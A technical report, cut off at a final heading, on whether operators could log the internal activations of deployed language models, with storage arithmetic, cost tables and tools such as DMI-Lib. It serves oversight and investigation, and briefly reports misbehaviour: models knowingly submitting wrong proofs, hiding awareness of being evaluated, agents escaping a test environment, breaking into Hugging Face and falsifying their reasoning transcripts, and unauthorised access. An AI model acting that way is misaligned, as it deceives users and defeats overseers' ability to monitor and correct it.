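# Feasibility of logging the internal activations of deployed language models

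## What activations are and what a log of them would hold

A language model is a program that continues text. To do this, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, which the software running the model normally discards within moments. Logging activations means saving those numbers while a model serves real users, so that someone can examine them later. People who investigate misbehaviour by AI systems, or who dispute what a system told them, have the most reason to want such a log. They usually have the text and want to know what the model represented internally while writing it. Whether an operator could keep such a log depends largely on its size, which follows from the model's design.

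### From tokens to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Software splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights. Its model card, *Kimi K2 Base*, lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, 61 layers and a width of 7,168.

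The width is the length of the list of numbers that the model carries for each token. At the start the model looks the token up in a table and retrieves its embedding, a list of 7,168 numbers. Each layer then reads the list, computes another of the same length from it and adds the two together. The running list is the residual stream. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the standard update in one line, which in simplified notation is

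h(next) = h + f(h)

where h begins as the embedding and f is the computation at that step. A layer makes two such additions. In the first, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector for "it" can come to carry something about the noun that "it" refers to. In the second, a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector on its own. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token on the basis of those scores.

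Attention runs only backwards, so the vector for token 500 depends only on tokens 1 to 500. Because the stream is a sum, a snapshot at layer 30 mixes together the contributions of all the layers up to that point. It will not include a fact that the model works out only at layer 45. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the sum grows with depth as layers add to it, so any one layer's share shrinks.

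### Prefill, decode and the key-value cache

A model handles text in two phases. In prefill it processes all the text it already has, such as the user's question, in parallel. In decode it writes new tokens one by one, with a separate pass through all the layers for each. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that the speed of arithmetic limits prefill, while the speed of memory limits decode, which is much slower per token.

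In both phases, attention uses certain activations from each earlier token. To avoid recomputing them for every new token, the serving software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Operators therefore already keep some activations, at least for as long as a response takes, but they do not keep the residual stream. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, explain that serving systems tightly allocate the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) to the cache and to handling many requests together, and that they aggressively reuse the space that intermediate results occupied. The monitoring built into mainstream serving software covers GPU use, errors and the path of a request through the system, but little of what the model computed.

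### How anyone reads an activation

A person cannot interpret an activation by reading its 7,168 raw numbers. The simplest tool for interpreting one is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a single property, such as deception. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds the results to produce a probe score. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes built for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is cheating on a task to collect its reward.

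A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, but other tools are more open-ended. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, many of which a person can interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, introduces a tool that produces prose instead. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training favours descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild.

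### Why keep activations at all

When a model tells a user something false, its activations might show whether it represented the claim as true and was mistaken, or represented it as false and made it anyway. The transcript may look the same in both cases.

There is decent evidence that what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the written descriptions that Anthropic's tool produced from its activations showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of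 real conversations from users who had opted in to training. An example closer to an ordinary dispute appears in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which records that an early version sometimes knowingly submitted incorrect proofs on hard mathematical problems. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out.

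These cases make it plausible that activations would help when a user asks a plain question and the model gives an answer that it internally represents as false. They don't show that activations do help, because none of them is a case of this kind.

Operators could keep the reasoning that models now write out before they answer, which is worth doing, but that text may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models can also falsify their written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, an AI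 evaluation group, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own reasoning. The agents had looked into ways of falsifying those transcripts, and about 7% of the ones that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

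Doubts about a model's conduct can also arise long after the event, when the tools for reading activations may have improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January 2026 incident in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside system. Anthropic identified the transcripts in August. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's researchers published the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had a version that more reliably surfaced the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The new lens is still a single linear map for each layer, so it could be applied to a suitable activation stored that spring.

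However, researchers fit a lens of this kind by computing gradients through the model itself, so an operator who keeps the activations but deletes the model cannot make new lenses. Training a new probe requires only activations with reliable labels. The readings are also well short of proof. Anthropic warns that its tool's written descriptions sometimes invent details that are absent from the conversation, and its researchers look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by independent methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. That rules out using it on all of a service's traffic, but is much less of an obstacle to examining a single disputed conversation.

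### The size of a log

The arithmetic is short. If the operator saves one snapshot of the residual stream after each layer, then

bytes per token = layers × width × bytes per number

Kimi K2 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, figures that also appear in the configuration code in NVIDIA's *bridge.models.kimi.kimi_provider*. Models commonly hold the residual stream in 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each. One layer therefore takes 7,168 × 2 = 14,336 bytes per token, and all 61 layers take 874,496 bytes, or about 874 KB. The token itself is a number below about 160,000, which is too large for 2 bytes but fits in a standard 4-byte integer. Logging the residual stream at every layer therefore takes about 219,000 times as much space as storing the tokens.

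The formula omits other internal signals that Yu and colleagues list as ones an operator might capture, including attention patterns, activations inside the feed-forward networks and slices of the KV cache. But an investigator who has the snapshots and the model's weights can recompute what happened inside any one layer, apart from small rounding differences, because each layer takes its input from the residual stream.

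Suppose a user relies on an answer from a conversation of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Sixty days later, the user says that the answer was false and that the model represented it as false when giving it. The table shows what the operator would have had to keep, using Kimi K2's dimensions.

| Record | Bytes per token | 2,000-token conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at all 61 layers | 874,496 | 1.75 GB |
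| Residual stream at one layer | 14,336 | 29 MB |
| One probe score per token | 4 | 8 KB |
| Token numbers only | 4 | 8 KB |

Even the 1.75 GB in the top row is manageable for a single conversation, since it is about the size of a downloaded film. But the operator cannot know which conversations users will dispute, so it must keep the record for all of them for at least the sixty days.

The model card *Kimi K3* gives the successor, from July 2026, the same width but more layers (93), so its residual stream takes 1.33 MB per token, or 2.67 GB for the same conversation. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the part of its KV cache that grows with the text at 22.9 GiB per million tokens. That is about 25 KB per token, less than a fiftieth of the residual stream.

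The residual stream is also changing. In Kimi K3, each layer reads a weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of a plain running sum. An operator could save those outputs and rebuild the mixtures from them, so the formula still gives a fair estimate, but it would not hold for some other designs. Raschka mentions in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that DeepSeek V4 widened the residual path and that GLM-5.3-Flash has four parallel residual streams. Logging all four would multiply the estimate for a given width by four.

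### Four kinds of record

A **full log** holds the residual stream at every layer for every token. It can support the widest range of future tools, because nobody has to decide beforehand which layer or property will matter.

A **single-layer log** holds the residual stream at one layer. For Kimi K2, it takes 1/61 of the space needed to log every layer. An investigator can still apply a new probe to it later if the probe works at that layer. The operator has to pick the layer before knowing what a dispute will be about.

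**Scores or summaries** are all that remain if the operator analyzes the activations immediately and then discards them. The record might be one probe score per token, one per conversation, or a list of active SAE features. Scores from a hundred probes would take up only 800 KB for the example conversation. But if a probe turns out to be poor, nobody can run a better one on the saved scores.

With **text and replay**, the operator stores the tokens instead of the activations. When a dispute arises, it runs the same model over the tokens again to recompute the activations. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the replay can process the whole conversation in prefill, the faster phase, including the text the model originally generated one token at a time. Some schemes also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the original activations, to check the replay against.

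Storing the text takes only 8 KB, but recomputing the activations from it requires the same weights and the exact token sequence, including any hidden instructions and retrieved documents that the user never saw. Sixty days later, the operator may no longer have those weights readily available. Henry reports that in the Hugging Face case, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either.

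## Goodfire's store of activations from a trillion-parameter model, scaled to production traffic

Goodfire has stored activations from a model of this size, so we can check the arithmetic against its figures. Its engineers ran about 3 billion tokens, roughly half as much text as English Wikipedia, through Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 that reasons in writing before it answers. They saved the residual stream at one layer for every token, which took up about 33 TB after compression.

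That comes to about 11 KB per token. The formula gives 14,336 bytes per token before compression, or 43 TB in total, so compression removed a little under a quarter, reducing each number from 16 bits to about 12. A saving this small is typical of compression that preserves the numbers exactly, because the last digits of an activation are close to random and barely compress. An operator who wants a much smaller log has to discard some of the information.

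### How Goodfire collected the activations

Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, too many for one GPU, so Goodfire split it across the eight GPUs of a single server, or node. A naive approach that processed 100 tokens per second would have taken about a year to collect the activations. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models that keeps GPUs busy by processing many texts at once. Each node then processed 14,000 tokens per second while saving activations, and ten nodes finished in six hours.

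The main risk to speed was that the GPUs would have to wait for slower parts of the machine. Goodfire avoided this by moving the data in stages:

1. When the chosen layer has finished and the eight GPUs have merged their partial results, the software copies the residual stream to a reserved area of GPU memory. The model carries on with the next layer.
2. The software adds a short note to a queue, recording where the copy is and which text it came from.
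3. A separate process waits until the copy is complete and moves it to the server's main memory.
4. Another process sorts the activations, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The volume of data was manageable. At 14,000 tokens per second, one layer produces about 200 MB per second on each node before compression, which is close to what a single hard disk can write. All 61 layers would produce about 12 GB per second.

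Sorting the activations was harder because, to save time, an inference server joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long batch and cuts long texts into pieces. Goodfire's software had to match each activation to its token and put the pieces back in order. In a log of real users, a mistake here could attach one person's activations to another person's conversation, which would be worse than having no record.

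Goodfire collected all this to train an SAE. It says that tens of millions of tokens are enough for smaller models but that a model of this size needs billions. Goodfire was able to steer the model's written reasoning by turning the resulting features up or down as the model ran. One stored layer can therefore support useful analysis, although this does not show whether the same layer would help settle a dispute about truthfulness.

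### Why live traffic is harder

Goodfire chose its text in advance. When it wanted the model's own responses, it could generate them first and then feed the finished text back in, so it only had to save activations during prefill. A live service generates its answers during decode, so to log activations as it runs, it has to save them during decode as well as prefill.

Inference servers often speed up decode with CUDA graphs, which are recordings of a fixed series of GPU operations that the chip can repeat with little overhead. A step that saves activations only under certain conditions is difficult to add to such a recording. Goodfire did not use CUDA graphs, since they matter much less in prefill. An operator who did the same would slow down its users' answers, on top of any delay from copying the activations.

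Slow disks would also not have been a problem for Goodfire, because the job would simply have finished later. If disks fall behind while users are waiting, the operator must either delay answers or lose part of the log.

An operator could copy Goodfire's method by replaying all of its saved text, but it would have to process everything twice. For a service that handles a trillion tokens a day, the replay would occupy about 830 nodes, or some 6,600 GPUs, around the clock at Goodfire's speed. Recomputing activations only for the conversations that users dispute would take far less compute.

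### From 3 billion tokens to a trillion a day

Storage grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Before compression, the activations for a trillion tokens take up 14.3 petabytes (PB; 1 PB is 1,000 TB) at one layer and 874 PB across all 61 layers.

A trillion tokens a day is a realistic load. Google's chief executive said in *I/O 2026* that top companies process about that many (Pichai, 2026). If an operator of that size deleted each day's log after six months, the store would level off at 2.6 exabytes (EB), or 2,600 PB, for one layer and 159 EB for all layers. The token IDs for the same six months would take up 728 TB, which fits on a few dozen hard disks.

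Many deployments are much smaller. Pichai also said that more than 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months. A customer at that level processes about 2.7 billion tokens a day, so a single-layer log would mean repeating Goodfire's harvest every day. Six months of that log would take up about 7 PB, which is large but ordinary for a big company. The full log would take up 437 PB over the same period.

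The largest operators process far more than a trillion tokens a day. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's APIs, which let other companies' software use its models, were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. That figure leaves out much of Google's own use of its models, for example in Search. In May, Pichai put the total across Google's products at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 105 trillion a day, and the APIs made up about a quarter of that.

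OpenAI (2026) reported in March that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. That figure doesn't include tokens from ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025* reports that Microsoft's Foundry service, which rents out models from many developers, processed over 500 trillion tokens, an average of about 1.4 trillion a day over the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. This average is probably well out of date, because Microsoft (2026) said in July that the number of Foundry customers processing tokens at a rate of a trillion a year had quadrupled in twelve months.

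The table applies Kimi K2's dimensions to these volumes and assumes six months of storage without compression.

| Traffic | Tokens per day | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 105 trillion | 274 EB | 16,700 EB |
| Google, APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 120 EB | 7,300 EB |
| OpenAI, APIs, March 2026 | 22 trillion | 56 EB | 3,400 EB |
| Microsoft Foundry, year to June 2025 | 1.4 trillion | 3.6 EB | 218 EB |

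These figures show the scale of the problem but are not estimates of what each company would store. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the number of layers or the width of their leading closed models, so any estimate has to borrow the dimensions of an open-weight model. A model with twice the layers and twice the width of Kimi K2 would need four times as much space for a full log. Much of the traffic goes to small models, which would need less.

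### What the storage would cost

There are two ways to price a log. An operator can rent space from a cloud provider or buy its own disks.

A reasonable assumption for rented space is $20 per terabyte per month for standard storage, which returns data immediately, and $1 for archive storage, which can take hours. These round numbers are close to large cloud providers' past list prices. Prices in 2026 may well be higher, which would raise the bill proportionally. Archive services also tend to charge extra for retrieving data, but that matters little if the operator only needs the occasional disputed conversation.

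The disks themselves cost about $14 per terabyte, based on the revenue of Western Digital, one of the world's three big makers of hard disks. According to *Earnings call transcript*, a summary of its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the company shipped 204 EB of capacity and took in $2.82 billion.

For an operator that handles a trillion tokens a day and keeps everything for six months, the costs would be as follows.

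| Record | Size | Standard storage, per month | Archive storage, per month | Disks alone, bought once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 layers | 159 EB | $3.2 billion | $159 million | $2.2 billion |
| One layer | 2.6 EB | $52 million | $2.6 million | $36 million |
| Token numbers | 728 TB | $15,000 | $730 | $10,000 |

At these prices, renting standard storage for one month costs more than buying the disks. The rental price also has to cover spare copies, servers, buildings, electricity and profit. Companies such as Google and Microsoft run their own data centres, so they would pay more than the figure in the last column but probably much less than the rental price.

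Whether these sums are large depends on what the operator earns from the same tokens. Pichai gave a rough indication when promoting Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model. He said a company that processes a trillion tokens a day would save over $1 billion a year by moving 80% of its work to Flash from other leading models, which cost more than twice as much. That is a saving of about $3.40 per million tokens moved, which implies that the other models cost roughly $3.40 to $6.80 per million.

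At that price, a customer would pay about one cent for the 2,000-token conversation in the running example. Keeping its full log for sixty days would cost about 7 cents in standard storage or about a third of a cent in archive storage. A single-layer log would cost about a tenth of a cent in standard storage and much less in archive storage.

These ratios are the same for small and large operators. On cost alone, a single-layer log looks affordable for almost anyone who charges for a model, but a full log looks barely plausible even in the cheapest storage. Free services are less able to afford either log because their users pay nothing towards it.

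### Whether there are enough disks

The largest operators would also be limited by the supply of disks. At Google's API volume, a six-month full log would need as much disk capacity as Western Digital would ship in nine years at that quarter's rate. The disks alone would cost about $100 billion, more than half of the $180 to $190 billion that Pichai expected Google to invest in 2026. Other disk makers add to the supply, but not enough to make such a log practical.

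A single-layer log at the same volume would need 120 EB, a little over half of Western Digital's quarterly output. The disks would cost about $1.7 billion, less than 1% of Google's planned investment. Google could afford them but might have to wait for delivery. Oninvest's *Shares of data storage companies soared after a strong report from Seagate*, citing Reuters, says Western Digital and its rival Seagate had sold all their capacity to the end of 2026. Blocks & Files' *Seagate profits surge as cloud giants snap up HAMR drives* gives a similar account of Seagate's nearline drives, the high-capacity disks that data centres use, and says cloud companies are driving the demand. A cloud company could log activations on disks it had already ordered, but it would have to divert them from other uses.

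Storing activations may become harder over time. Traffic through Google's APIs more than quadrupled in the year to October 2026, according to Rijo, while the disk capacity that Western Digital shipped grew by 23% in the year to its fiscal first quarter. If tokens keep growing this much faster than disk capacity, even a single-layer log will take up a rising share of the world's disks. At the 40% growth that Google reported for its latest quarter, a log that keeps six months of activations would roughly double in size every six months.

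### Which assumptions matter most

The 159 EB figure assumes that the operator stores every layer's activations at 16-bit precision for every token and deletes nothing for six months. The next table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions at a time, again for a trillion tokens a day.

| Change | Size of the log | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 159 EB | Nothing |
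| One layer instead of 61 | 2.6 EB | Anything that shows only at other layers |
| Sample of 1% of conversations | 1.6 EB | The other 99% of conversations |
| Sixty days instead of six months | 52 EB | Disputes that arise later |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 80 EB | Some precision |
| Repeated text stored once, if half is repeated | 80 EB | Nothing, if the matching is reliable |

Sampling gives the largest reduction, but it works poorly for disputes. A small random sample can show an operator how often a model behaves in a certain way, but there is only a 1% chance that it includes the particular answer a user complains about. An operator could instead log all traffic in areas where complaints are likely or serious, such as medical advice, if it can identify that traffic beforehand.

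Storing fewer layers saves nearly as much space and still covers every conversation. A compromise would be to store six layers spread through the model, which would take about 16 EB and make the operator less likely to miss the layer that mattered.

Rounding activations to 8 bits cuts the log to half its size at best, and rounding to 4 bits cuts it to a quarter. Probes can probably tolerate some rounding, since they add up thousands of numbers and small errors tend to cancel. But activations often contain a few values much larger than the rest, and crude rounding can distort the smaller ones, so an operator would need to test its probes on rounded activations first. Rounding also removes some of the same bits that compression would, so the savings from the two partly overlap.

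Repeated text reduces the storage needed, but the amount is harder to estimate. Many services start every conversation with the same long instructions. Because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, an identical opening produces the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences, and the operator needs to store them only once. The saving applies only to text that is identical from the first token onwards. If two conversations quote the same document after different openings, the document's activations will differ.

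A service can also process the same text many times during a conversation. Suppose the 2,000-token conversation has ten turns of 200 tokens each, and the user's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. The service then processes 200 tokens, then 400, and so on up to 2,000, for a total of 11,000. Only 2,000 of those are new, so storing the activations for each new token once would reduce the log by more than 80%. Software agents can repeat far more text because they may call a model dozens of times during one task. The published token volumes do not separate new text from repeated text. If they count repeats in full, the log sizes in the tables above could be several times too large.

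Retention offers the least room, since it cannot fall below sixty days in the running example.

Several of these savings multiply when combined. An operator that handles a trillion tokens a day could store one layer's activations as 8-bit numbers, keep them for sixty days, and skip repeated text. If half of its tokens were repeats, the log would need about 215 PB of disks, costing about $3 million. At Google's API volume, the same design would need about 10 EB, or roughly 5% of the storage capacity Western Digital ships in a quarter.

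## DMI-Lib: copying activations off the chip while users are being served

DMI-Lib is a research tool for saving activations while a server responds to users. This is harder than Goodfire's case, where writing to disk could fall behind because nobody was waiting for an answer. Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland released DMI-Lib in May 2026 and measured how much it slows a model down.

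### What makes a live server hard to read

Goodfire already had to sort activations from batches that mixed unrelated texts. On a live server, the batch also changes at every step as requests join and leave, and it can mix prefill for some users with decode for others. A position in the batch may pass from one user to another within a few milliseconds, so the software has to track which user each position belongs to.

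CUDA graphs, the recordings of GPU operations that Goodfire did not use, are a bigger obstacle in decode. A server makes one recording for each of a fixed set of batch sizes (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026, *OrigaMI*). Replaying a recording repeats the same operations at the same memory addresses, without involving the server's main processor (CPU). The standard way to read an activation is a hook, a small Python function that the CPU runs when part of the model finishes. Hooks do not run during a replay, so an operator who uses them has to turn CUDA graphs off. According to *ProbeX*, an open-source project that tests safety probes on live servers, this nearly tripled the time per token on vLLM, a popular inference server, when it handled one request at a time.

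GPU memory is also scarce. Any space set aside for activations leaves less for the KV cache, so the server can handle fewer users at once.

Finally, the activations must leave the GPU through its link to the host computer. On an H100, the NVIDIA chip used in the main tests, this link carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. The chip's memory is roughly fifty times faster, so a model can produce activations much faster than the link can remove them.

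### How DMI-Lib gets the activations out

DMI-Lib moves activations in stages, as Goodfire's software did, but it also works with CUDA graphs:

1. Before the server makes its recordings, the operator inserts a hook at each point it wants to observe. The hook is a GPU operation instead of a Python function, so it becomes part of the recording. It copies the activation to a reserved area of GPU memory, and the model carries on.
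2. The reserved area is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the software reuses from the beginning when it reaches the end. After each copy, the GPU posts a short note giving the activation's location and length.
3. A program on the CPU watches for these notes. When enough have accumulated, it moves the activations across the link in bulk while the GPU continues computing.
4. The program matches the activations to a separate list of the requests and tokens in each batch, then cuts the batch into one record per request.
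5. It sends the records to ClickHouse, a database that can sit on disk or in memory.

If a model is spread over several GPUs, each GPU has its own ring buffer and labels its records so an investigator can join them later.

In a test on a small model, Yu and colleagues found that ordinary hooks slowed prefill by 114% and decode by 117%. DMI-Lib slowed prefill by 1.4% and decode by 5%. Without its ring buffer, those slowdowns rose to 22% and 64%. The buffer takes up little memory. A 2 GB buffer reduced the number of requests an H100 running Qwen3-14B could handle at once from 124 to 116.

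### What it cost in tests

The main tests ran three open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B) on a single H100. The prompts came from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In the offline tests, the server processed 500 requests as fast as it could. In the online tests, requests arrived at random times for 30 seconds, at average rates of 1 to 256 per second.

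| Test | Activations captured | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Residual stream at every layer, plus final outputs | 1.0–3.3% |
| Offline | Seven points in every layer | 0.4–6.8% |
| Online, moderate load | Residual stream at every layer | About 6% on average |
| Prefill only, overloaded | All 325 available points | 575–726% |

The online result is the most relevant to a commercial service. At up to 16 requests per second, copying the activations increased the delay per token by less than 10%. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, took 7.3 milliseconds per token instead of 7.0, a difference a user would not notice. With conversations of average length, 16 requests per second amount to roughly 12,000 tokens and 3 GB of residual stream per second.

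However, these tests kept the database in memory. In a separate offline test on Qwen3-4B, writing to disk added 4.86% to the running time over a run with no database. The test processed only about 1,000 tokens per second, which amounts to 0.2 GB of residual stream per second, plus the model's scores for possible next tokens. Yu and colleagues did not test writing to disk while serving online traffic.

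### When the link overflows

In the overload test, activations arrived faster than the link could carry them, so the ring buffer filled, the model had to wait, and the work took roughly seven to eight times as long. A larger buffer would only delay this. The test was harsher than a full log would be because its 325 points included attention patterns, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. With a small set of hooks, the slowdown in the same prefill-only setting was 13–32%.

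An operator can choose what DMI-Lib does when the buffer runs low on space. By default, it saves everything and makes the model wait. Under the "best-effort" policy, the model keeps running and DMI-Lib stops recording some requests. In a separate overload test, the best-effort policy cut the slowdown from 692% to 56%.

Most of the record was probably lost in the faster run. If the link was already at full speed in the slower run, it could have carried at most about a fifth as much data in the faster one.

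### Why gaps matter in a dispute

Losing data this way may be acceptable to a researcher who wants typical examples, but it is a serious problem for a log meant as evidence. The gaps appear when the service is busy, so they are not random. One of DMI-Lib's dropping rules removes the newest requests first, since older ones are closer to finishing. A new request is usually still in prefill, so the log may be missing the activations for the user's question.

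Another rule keeps requests that match a pattern the operator chooses and drops others first. This could preserve records of medical conversations, for example, but it also lets the operator decide whose conversations stay on record. A user who finds a disputed answer missing from the log would have reason to ask why.

At a minimum, the operator should record which tokens it dropped, when, and under what rule. OrigaMI, a research system for running probes inside vLLM, offers a precedent by marking its output as incomplete when a buffer for attention data overflows. If the operator also keeps the text, it can try to recompute the missing activations.

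Some gaps arise without any decision to drop data. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes a probe that was designed to sample one call in 64 but collected nothing during an entire workload. The server's recordings happened to omit the probe, so every replay omitted it too. The probe also added no overhead, which an operator could easily have mistaken for efficient design. An operator therefore needs to check continuously that new activations are arriving.

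Activations can also be missing from the log when a prompt begins with text the server has already processed. The server can reuse the KV cache and skip those tokens, so there is no new residual stream to copy. In *ProbeX*'s test with shared openings, monitors that read tokens inside the prompt missed 94.4% of those tokens. Recomputing everything cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2. A log can avoid that slowdown by pointing to the activations saved the first time, provided the operator still has them.

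### Whether recording changes the answer

A hook can slightly alter the model's output. Normally, the software merges neighbouring operations and keeps their intermediate results at 32-bit precision. A hook placed between them forces the software to write the result to memory, often rounding it to 16 bits.

In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, hooks on the residual stream left the output bit-for-bit identical. Hooks on the queries and keys (the vectors that attention compares) changed it slightly at 16-bit precision. Such a small difference could occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer would then diverge. Logging the residual stream looks safe on this evidence, but an operator would need to repeat the test on its own model.

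### How other tools compare

vLLM-Hook, from IBM, did badly in the online tests. Even at one request per second, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, because the tool paused the model for every copy and prevented it from using CUDA graphs. That result is now out of date. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a November version that keeps the graphs and adds only a "small decoding overhead", though they give no figure.

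vLLM-Lens, a plugin for interpretability research, works on much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. It uses ordinary Python hooks, however, and *ProbeX* reports that this turns off CUDA graphs for the whole server. It slowed vLLM by about 20% when saving one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model. That is fine for an experiment but expensive for a service with users waiting.

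vLLM also has a built-in way to save activations. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, notes that it saves only the prompt's tokens, so an operator would have to feed each finished answer back in to capture the part a user disputes. ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, by DMI-Lib's own developers, reports that this feature slowed prefill by 41.7% on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip. DMI-Lib slowed it by only 2.7% while capturing 13 times as much data.

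The second figure needs some caution because, at the reported 24,000 tokens per second, DMI-Lib would have been capturing about 59 GB/s, nearly twice what an A100's link to the host can carry. It may have held a short burst in GPU memory or dropped some data, but it cannot have sent everything to the host at that rate for long.

OrigaMI runs probes on the GPU and exports only their results, typically a few bytes per request, so it largely avoids the link but does not keep the activations themselves. Blum and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 1.84% across nine applications and four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters.

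### Which part gives out first for a trillion-parameter model

At Goodfire's speed of 14,000 tokens per second, each eight-GPU node running Kimi K2 produces about 0.2 GB/s of activations for one layer and 12.2 GB/s for all 61.

NVIDIA's *Storage Architecture* gives guidelines for the shared storage in its H100 clusters. A unit of 32 nodes should be able to write 7 GB/s in the lowest tier and 62 GB/s in the highest. The next table divides those figures equally among the nodes and shows how much of each part's capacity a log would use.

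| Part of the system | Capacity per node | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU's link to the host | 64 GB/s | 0.3% | 19% |
| Network to storage | 80 GB/s | 0.3% | 15% |
| Shared storage, highest tier | 1.9 GB/s | 10% | 630% |
| Shared storage, lowest tier | 0.2 GB/s | 92% | 5,600% |

Shared storage therefore reaches its limit first, well before the network or the chip's link. Even the highest tier could keep up with only about nine layers, and only if nothing else was using it. Newer clusters do not solve this problem. NVIDIA's *High Performance Storage Architecture*, which covers the latest generation, recommends at most 141 GB/s of writes for 72 nodes. That is again about 2 GB/s per node, although the newer chips process tokens faster.

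The drives inside each node could store the log during a busy period, but not for much longer. A full log would fill 30 TB of flash storage, a typical amount for such a server, in about 40 minutes.

If an operator built separate storage for the log, speed would no longer be the main problem, because enough disks to hold the log would also be enough to write it. One node running continuously would produce about 63 PB of full logs in sixty days, which would fill more than 2,000 disks of 30 TB. Those disks could write over 400 GB/s, more than thirty times the rate at which the node produces the log. The operator would still need the servers and network connections to use them.

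No test described here combines all the conditions of a frontier service. Goodfire captured activations from a trillion-parameter model, but only from one layer and only during prefill. DMI-Lib captured every layer during live decoding, but the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and its multi-GPU tests ran offline on at most four GPUs. Its project page, *DMI*, calls it a research preview and lists support for only three model families, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. An operator would still need to test DMI-Lib on a model spread across many nodes, with disks writing continuously and traffic varying over weeks instead of 30 seconds.

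## OpenAI's prompt cache: activations already kept for up to a day

DMI-Lib is a research tool, but large providers routinely save one kind of activation from live traffic. Many keep the KV cache, which consists of activations called keys and values, for minutes, hours or days after a response ends, in case the same text is sent again.

### What OpenAI keeps and why it pays

OpenAI calls this prompt caching and turns it on by default. According to OpenAI's developer guide in November 2026, the cache holds key-value tensors (arrays of numbers), "not the tokens themselves". OpenAI may store these tensors, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that house its GPUs.

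Caching saves computation because much of the text a service processes is repeated. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the server can load the saved keys and values and run prefill only on the rest.

OpenAI charges more than its ordinary input price to write a prompt to the cache and much less to read it back. Customers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours. The table gives the cost as a multiple of the ordinary price of processing the prompt once.

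| | No caching | 30-minute lifetime | 12-hour lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Each later request | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two requests in total | 2 | 1.35 | 2.6 |
| Ten requests in total | 10 | 2.15 | 3.4 |

The 30-minute option therefore pays off the first time a customer reuses a prompt, and the 12-hour option pays off the second time. On two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, cache reads cost 5% of the ordinary price.

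### How DeepSeek moved its cache to disk

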